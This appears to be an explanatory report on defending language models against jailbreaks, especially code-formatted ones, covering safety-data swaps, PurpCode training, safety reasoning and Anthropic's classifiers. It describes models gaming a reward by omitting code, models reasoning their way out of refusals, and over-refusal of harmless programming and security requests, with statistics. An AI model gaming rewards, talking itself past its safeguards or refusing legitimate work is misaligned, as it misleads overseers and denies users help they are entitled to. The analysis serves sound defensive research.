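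Most large developers would be unable to remove code from their training data, because their coding assistants depend on it, as do agents that write scripts, call other programs and repair software. Zhao and colleagues report that code typically makes up 10 to 30 per cent of a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus, and they link training on code to advances in software engineering and tool use.

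The little evidence available suggests that models learn to program less well if developers leave code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, when they have more control over the examples. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two models on instructions that included programming tasks. The one pretrained on text alone scored 5.6 out of 100 for writing code, and the one pretrained on text and code scored 24.9. The score measures how closely a program resembles a reference answer, not whether it works, and both models were small and old by current standards. But the gap is large, and a modern coding assistant needs far more skill than either model had.

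Machine-written training data doesn't look like a full substitute either. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 per cent of a pretraining mixture and measured the effect on coding. It advises developers to use mainly the data source most closely aligned with coding and to limit the share of curated synthetic data.

The reasoning benefit would be easier to replace. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of mathematics fixed but increased the proportion of highly structured, step-by-step material. This substantially improved results on difficult problems and lowered programming scores by only about 1 per cent. A developer who wanted better reasoning but didn't need programming ability could probably use such material instead of standalone programs.

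That option might suit a company building a model for customer service or translation. Safety would give the company little reason to choose it, though, since the models pretrained without code were barely better at resisting jailbreaks than those pretrained with it. Removing only the code that doesn't help reasoning is also difficult. If prose that explains code is the useful part, a developer would want to keep it, but it also teaches a model to connect a programming task with its purpose. A model trained on that prose might still understand a harmful request written as code, while being much worse at the programming that customers want.

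## Can developers keep the code and close the gap?

Developers have already made several published attacks less effective while still training models on code, and Huang and colleagues found that newer models generally resist these attacks better. Developers can go further by changing the safety examples, training the model to reason about requests, or adding a separate program that checks conversations. Any of these changes could also make a model refuse ordinary programming work, so we need to know how they affect harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

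### Different safety examples

Chang and colleagues found that changing the safety data had a much larger effect than removing code did in our reading of their results. They replaced the 110,800 safety examples in their supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Each set contained 52,123 refusals of harmful requests. They kept the other 755,338 fine-tuning examples and the preference tuning the same.

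| Pretraining data | Change | Judged non-refusal rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (filtered web pages) | new safety data | 49% | 25% |
| 25% DCLM-Baseline, 75% Dolma | new safety data | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| 50% DCLM-Baseline, 50% Dolma | new safety data | 52.1% | 38.2% |
| Dolma 1.7 | code removed from pretraining | 54.5% | 53.6% |

The two mixtures with Dolma include code, and the models trained on them still became more resistant to jailbreaks. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the new safety data would make the models more vulnerable. Nearly 50,000 of the original examples came from WildJailbreak, which also supplied most of the test prompts.

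Only twelve models received the new data, six from the first recipe and three from each of the others, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. We estimate a standard error of less than 3 points for each drop, based on the variation between runs and rounds of post-training.

Errors by the judge are a bigger problem. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from the first recipe's new models by hand and confirmed about 76 per cent of the judge's non-refusal labels. In the earlier audit of models with the original safety data, they confirmed 53 per cent. The judge therefore probably overcounted failures more for the original models than for the new ones.

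Chang and colleagues don't correct the new rates for this. If we multiply the 25 per cent by the share of labels they confirmed, we get about 19 per cent. The published corrected rate for the same recipe with the original data is about 26 per cent, so the fall would be 7 points instead of 24. However, the earlier audit confirmed 75 per cent of the labels for this recipe, based on only ten answers. Using that share would make the fall about 17 points. The true fall is uncertain, but both estimates are far above the half-point change in corrected rates from removing code.

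It is also unclear which jailbreaks the new data helped against, because the published averages combine the WildJailbreak prompts with the human-written templates. The set of prompts that succeeded changed much more on WildJailbreak than on the templates. For models from the same pretraining run, the correlation between each prompt's success rates under the two sets of safety data was 0.39 on WildJailbreak and 0.82 on the templates. But these correlations don't show where the average success rate fell most.

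The new data had fewer refusals overall than the original set, so it didn't work by adding more. The original set included 10,087 refusals of harmless requests, while the new one had none. Their absence might also make over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, less common, but the comparison covers only harmful prompts. With the original data, the first recipe's models refused between 26 and 43 per cent of 1,774 harmless prompts, many chosen because they look suspicious. These were not mainly programming requests, so how much over-refusal affects programmers is unknown.

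Later training can also change how often a model refuses. Chang and colleagues tested three published versions of Ai2's OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. The share of jailbreak prompts the model did not refuse was 25 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 39 per cent after preference tuning and 43 per cent after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 56 to 70 per cent. The later stages seem to have made the model more willing to answer in general.

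### Safety training that includes code

The swap mostly tested jailbreaks written in prose. Developers can include code in the safety training to reduce a weakness specific to code. When Liang and colleagues tried this on a small scale, it weakened their own attack but didn't stop it. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more extensive method, which won the defenders' prize in an Amazon contest where university teams attacked one another's coding models.

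PurpCode aims to train a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks and avoids security flaws when it writes ordinary programs. The researchers collected 24,000 malicious requests and wrote 69,000 prompts likely to produce insecure code, then created about 33,500 disguised versions. This internal red-teaming, in which developers attack their own model to find its weaknesses, supplied most of the safety training material.

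In the first stage, "rule learning", the model receives written rules with each request. It must analyse the user's intention, then decide whether to refuse or help with the safe part. The rules also list what it may do, such as explain security concepts. For programming tasks, it gets advice about the particular flaws the request might lead to. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, each with a safety analysis, and automatic checks select one that passes. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them.

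The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts. One program looks for security flaws, another runs the code to see if it works, and a language model judges whether an answer helps with an attack. At first the model learned to score well by leaving out code, because an answer with no code can't contain insecure code. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for insecure code.

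That reward alone would still encourage over-refusal. If the model has probability p of writing secure code, an attempt earns p on average and a refusal earns 0.8, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 0.8. But about 40 per cent of the prompts were ordinary programming problems or basic security questions, on which a refusal earned nothing. Refusing everything would have lost the model a large share of the possible reward, so it had to learn when to refuse.

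The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after this training. SafeCoder is an earlier method for teaching models to write secure code, which the researchers applied to the same model.

| Test | Before | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Code without detected flaws, on a test called CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
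| Harmless cybersecurity requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| Harmless coding requests answered with secure code | 83.9% | 51.1% | 97.3% |
| Programming problems solved | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder wrote secure code on that test but refused nearly three quarters of the harmless cybersecurity requests, and it became much worse at programming. PurpCode wrote similarly secure code and answered more harmless requests than the original model. So a model can learn to be careful with code without becoming less useful to programmers, but this depends on the training method.

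PurpCode's effect on refusals of harmful requests is less clear. The original model already responded safely 99.1 per cent of the time, so it had almost no room to improve. After training, the rate fell to 96.2 per cent, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. But a version trained with a different sampling procedure scored 99.2 per cent, so the method doesn't always cause the drop. On requests written by the contest's attackers, the score was 96.1 per cent before training and 96.8 per cent after. Training clearly improved the security of the model's code, which matters to programmers but has little to do with jailbreaks.

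The results for harmless requests also have limits. The team itself wrote the test of harmless coding requests, although people selected the final 589 prompts by hand. After rule learning alone, the larger, 32-billion-parameter version refused far too many harmless cybersecurity requests. After reinforcement learning, it answered 92.7 per cent of them, compared with 96.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini.

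### Reasoning before answering

PurpCode also trains the model to write a safety analysis before each answer. This follows OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written safety rules and practises reasoning about them. If a harmful request is written in code or a cipher, the model might work out what the user wants while it reasons, and then refuse. Bin Safi's experiment with decoding before answering gives this idea some support, although none of those requests was code.

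The closest test in *PurpCode* used requests containing words drawn in typed characters. The 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model responded safely 99.6 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 99.4 per cent, and Qwen3-32B 77.3 per cent, although Qwen3-32B also reasons before answering and had the same safety instructions. Reasoning alone evidently isn't enough, and what a model has learned to reason about probably matters more. We can't be sure, because the PurpCode model was built from an older Qwen model and differs from Qwen3-32B in other ways.

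Qwen3-32B also answered only 77.5 per cent of harmless cybersecurity requests, fewer than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore be comparatively easy to jailbreak and still refuse many legitimate requests.

A longer chain of thought may not do much for safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's activations at the start of its reasoning strongly indicate whether it will refuse, and that the later reasoning often has little effect on the decision. If this also applies to code, a model that misses the harm in a program at first may not correct itself later. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one study in which skipping the reasoning improved resistance to jailbreaks, and another in which safety instructions worked better inside the model's reasoning than in the user's prompt.

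Even training on harmless reasoning problems can weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that reason their way out of refusing after such training, including one trained on 1,000 examples from science and mathematics. Mixing in a small number of examples that reason about safety was enough to restore that model's refusals, which again suggests that the content of the reasoning matters more than the amount.

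Evidence on code-formatted requests is hard to find. *SAVeR²* (2026), which rewards models for sound safety reasoning, reports tests against GCG's optimised strings and two methods that revise requests in prose. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trains models to follow safety guidelines they have written themselves, and tests them against attacks that optimise a template or a suffix. It also cites earlier assessments that found stronger reasoning didn't remove the risk of jailbreaks. Resisting these attacks doesn't show that a model will recognise a harmful request written as a program. A better test would send the same harmful requests in prose, code and ciphers to one model before and after safety-reasoning training, along with harmless programming tasks in each format.

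### Separate classifiers

Developers can also intervene outside the model, and some early methods altered the request before the model read it. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that paraphrasing or randomly changing code-formatted requests lowered the attack success rate by at most 12 points on four of five models. On the fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, random changes lowered it by 34 to 52 points.

A classifier checks whether a conversation is harmful without changing the request. It can block a reply even when the main model doesn't refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers learn from machine-written examples based on a set of rules about those subjects.

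The system works in two stages. The first uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations the main model has already computed. For a token with activation a, it calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In training, the researchers average the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful. If the first stage finds a conversation suspicious, a second stage examines it with another probe and a separate language model. Most conversations never need the more expensive check.

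This design might suit code because a probe that keeps checking during the reply could use the weak harm signal that Chua and colleagues detected while models answered code-formatted attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe for weapons-related subjects and don't report how well it detects harmful requests written as code in general.

The previous system had refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed 23 per cent more computing. The new one flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic in a trial where it didn't block anything, and it used less than a fortieth of the computing needed by an intermediate version. Paid testers spent over 1,700 hours trying, and none found a single method that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

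Cunningham and colleagues also report that judging each reply together with the request roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. With so few discoveries, chance could explain the difference. All the researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was evaluating its own product.

A flag rate of 0.05 per cent can affect a much larger share of coding jobs, because an agent may need hundreds of exchanges to finish one. If each exchange had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of being blocked, about 10 per cent of jobs with 200 exchanges would meet at least one block. At 0.38 per cent, about 53 per cent would. Real blocks probably cluster in certain subjects, so most programmers would never see one and a few would see many. Some of the flagged exchanges may also be real attempts at misuse.

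Cybersecurity requests are harder to screen than weapons chemistry requests, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the company's Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but gives no rate.

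Some of these errors are deliberate. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then usually reaches only harmless material. The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

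According to it-daily's *False Positives*, developers have complained that Fable 5 wouldn't even look for unused lines in a program without switching to the older model. Low-level work in C, C++ and Rust seems to be affected most, and words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary Rust keyword, can cause a block. These individual complaints don't show how often this happens, but they fit Anthropic's description of the drawback. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's.

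A better classifier can remove some of these mistakes, but a request to find vulnerabilities may look identical whether it comes from a program's owner or an attacker. Anthropic has also considered who is asking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. This spares those organisations many wrongful refusals, but it does not help an ordinary programmer whose harmless request looks suspicious.
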